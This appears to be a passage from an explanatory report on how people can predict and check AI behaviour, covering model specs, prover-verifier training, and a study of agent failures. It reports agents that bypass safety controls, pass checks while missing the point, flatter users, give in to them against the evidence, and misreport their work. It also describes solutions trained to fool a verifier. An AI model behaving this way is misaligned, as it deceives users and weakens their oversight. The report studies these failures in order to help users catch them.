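Microsoft's draft code of conduct, from September 2026, has firmer limits. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, a model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. If the user's employer required approval for such emails, the user could predict that the model would not send this one without approval. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so it can't be used to predict how current products behave.

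### Whether models follow the documents and people read them

A document about intended behaviour helps people predict a model only if the model follows it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) relays a Reuters report that OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec. The company is exploring new ways to train them. A user who relied on the new text in December 2026 would therefore be basing predictions partly on OpenAI's plans.

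OpenAI has tested how well its models follow earlier versions of its Model Spec. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* describes tests with routine and complex scenarios, as well as a pilot study with more than 1,000 users. Early results showed an improvement. To decide when to check a model, users would need to know how often it departs from the Spec and on which kinds of request, which an improvement alone doesn't show.

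Few ordinary users probably read the document. techyes quotes Joanne Jang, then on OpenAI's model behaviour team, as worrying that it was so long that few people would have time to take in its nuances. Researchers could test its value to laypeople by asking two groups to predict the model's replies after only one group has read a relevant page of the Spec. Mowshowitz criticises the new examples because in many of them several considerations point to the same answer, so they don't teach the reader what the model should do when considerations conflict. This is likely to be a problem for laypeople, who probably learn more from examples than from statements of principle and need most help with the hard cases.

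### Training for answers that people can check

Developers can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI found that training a model only to get school mathematics problems right could make its solutions harder to follow. They then trained it together with a smaller model that judged whether each solution was correct. They rewarded the larger model sometimes for correct solutions that the smaller one accepted, and sometimes for wrong solutions that it mistakenly accepted. This pushed the smaller model to spot errors and the larger one to make its correct solutions clear.

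People with limited time became better at judging the honest solutions, even though only the smaller model had judged solutions during training. But they became worse at judging the deceptive ones, so a clear style alone is no reason to trust a solution. The clearer model also got fewer problems right than a model trained only for correctness.

Whether a clearer model is worth some loss of accuracy depends on how many mistakes the clarity helps people catch. If one model gets 90 of 100 answers right but writes solutions nobody can check, its users accept 10 wrong answers. Users of a clearer model that gets 85 right will accept fewer than 10 if they catch at least 6 of its 15 mistakes, but they have to do the checking and may reject some right answers. For a user who never checks, the more accurate model is better.

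Having one model find the answer and another rewrite it for readers might avoid this trade-off. But the rewrite would have to match the original, and the readable and formal versions of the AI-generated proof did not match. Rewarding a model for explanations that make it more predictable, as Hase and Potts did, has also had mixed results.

### Which surprises matter when people delegate

An agent can surprise its users by how it works as well as by the result. *Babysitting AI Agents* sorts 6,623 failures that Reddit users described between January 2025 and June 2026 into 23 types. Seventy-three people who regularly used agents then saw scenarios of these failures. Each person rated five types, so each type received 14 to 17 ratings.

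| What the agent does | Share of failures on Reddit | Raters who had experienced it |
|---|---|---|
| Gives in to the user against the evidence | 1.4% | 15 of 17 |
| Flatters or apologises too much | 1.3% | 13 of 16 |
| Sounds more certain than it should | 3.6% | 13 of 17 |
| Keeps running without making progress | 15.4% | 11 of 17 |
| Bypasses a safety or security control | 1.3% | 5 of 17 |
| Passes a check but misses the point | 1.9% | 4 of 17 |
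| Exposes private information | 2.5% | 1 of 14 |

The failures people complain about online are evidently not the ones they meet most often, and the most common failures are not the most serious. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the seriousness of bypassing a control at 4.24, exposing information at 4.14, and asking for permission the user had already given at only 1.93. This suggests that an agent should ask when in doubt, although each participant judged a single incident, and repeated needless questions might bother them more.

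Participants also tended to think that more serious failures would be harder to notice (the correlation across the 23 types was −0.61). This is a problem for any design that relies on users to object when something goes wrong. It also limits the figures for experience, because people can report only the failures they noticed. Nearly half of the participants worked in software engineering, so laypeople might notice even fewer of them.

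In ordinary chatbot conversations, too, users often give no sign of a problem. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used an AI model to classify 100,000 conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model identified some kind of failure in 63% of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. Typically, the chatbot answered a slightly different question from the one the user meant, and the answer looked plausible enough that neither side remarked on it.

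The figure of 79% probably overstates how often people overlook failures. Most of the conversations consisted of a single message and reply, and a dissatisfied user may have just left. In longer conversations the share was about half. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old messages, and report that these models failed less often but that most of their failures were still invisible. However, no user saw the new replies, so a failure could hardly have become visible. Even so, a company that waits for complaints will miss many failures.

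Participants in *Babysitting AI Agents* most often said they would prevent a failure from happening again by giving the agent better instructions. But ignoring an explicit instruction was the second most common failure in the Reddit reports, although failures to follow instructions and plans fell from 31% to 21% of the reports over the 18 months. A restriction that other software enforces is usually more reliable than an instruction. A user who gives an agent access to only one folder can predict, without knowing how it interprets instructions, that it won't delete files elsewhere unless it finds a way around the restriction.

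The researchers recommend that agents show users a preview of the whole task before starting, particularly if the consequences are serious. A traveller who reads "cancel the old flight, then look for a new one" can object to the order before the agent cancels the flight.

### Warmth and accurate expectations

A friendly manner makes a system more pleasant to use, but it can also suggest abilities the system lacks. One Reddit user described an agent that got stuck in a loop, apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. When a person apologises, it usually means they have understood the mistake and will try not to repeat it, but the agent's apologies were not a sign of either.

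OpenAI has removed some language about warmth from its Spec. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the company dropped most of the style rules and now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant". Mowshowitz objects that the deleted guidance included sections on loving humanity and being curious, which are more than matters of style. The objection has some force, since a system that really gave weight to people's welfare would act differently, for instance by warning the author of the angry email. Warm words give people accurate expectations only if the system also acts this way. An agent should say "sorry" only if it has changed its approach, and if it can't, it would do better to report that it is stuck.

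### Personalisation and consistency

People asking for the same thing often want different answers. *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined the follow-up messages in 12,000 chatbot conversations to find out what users had hoped for. It found an average of 2.9 expectations per conversation, which users had mostly left unstated at first. GPT-4o did best of the six models tested, but its replies scored only 2.72 for meeting these expectations, on a scale from 1 to 5.

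The models in this study are old, and the test was hard. Li and colleagues took the expectations from messages in which users asked for something they had not received, and some users may have thought of the request only after reading the first reply. The results still support personalisation, because a chatbot that remembers its user is more likely to guess what they left out.

Personalisation may make the chatbot more predictable to its regular user, who comes to expect short answers or vegetarian recipes. It also makes other people's experience a poorer guide to how one's own chatbot will behave. If a friend's assistant always asks before it spends money, that may be because of something the friend once told it.

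In the revised Spec, OpenAI explains how conversations and memories should inform the model's view of what a user wants. According to Mowshowitz, the model should use this information silently or naturally where possible. Such replies read better, but users can't tell which memory influenced them. A short list of the memories used, shown on request, would let users spot a wrong one and correct it. A button for answering the same question without any memories would let them see what difference the memories make.

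### Detail and readability

Many agents already show every action they take, but *Babysitting AI Agents* describes these records as cumbersome to inspect. They list actions in order, so users have to work out which part of the task each one belonged to. The paper suggests grouping actions by goal instead.

A summary is easier to read, but it may be wrong if the agent writes it. In about a tenth of the failures reported on Reddit, the agent misreported what it had done. One user found that an agent had updated only 14 of the 15 files it reported updating. A participant in the study had learned to compare the files before and after instead of trusting the agent's account. Programmers have tools for comparing files, and the researchers suggest that other users could get screenshots or short video replays.

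In the restaurant example, the summary "table booked for eleven" is easy to read but wrong. A full log of the call would repeat the error, because the software had already transcribed "seven" as "eleven". Attaching a few seconds of the recording to the summary would let the user hear the employee say "seven".
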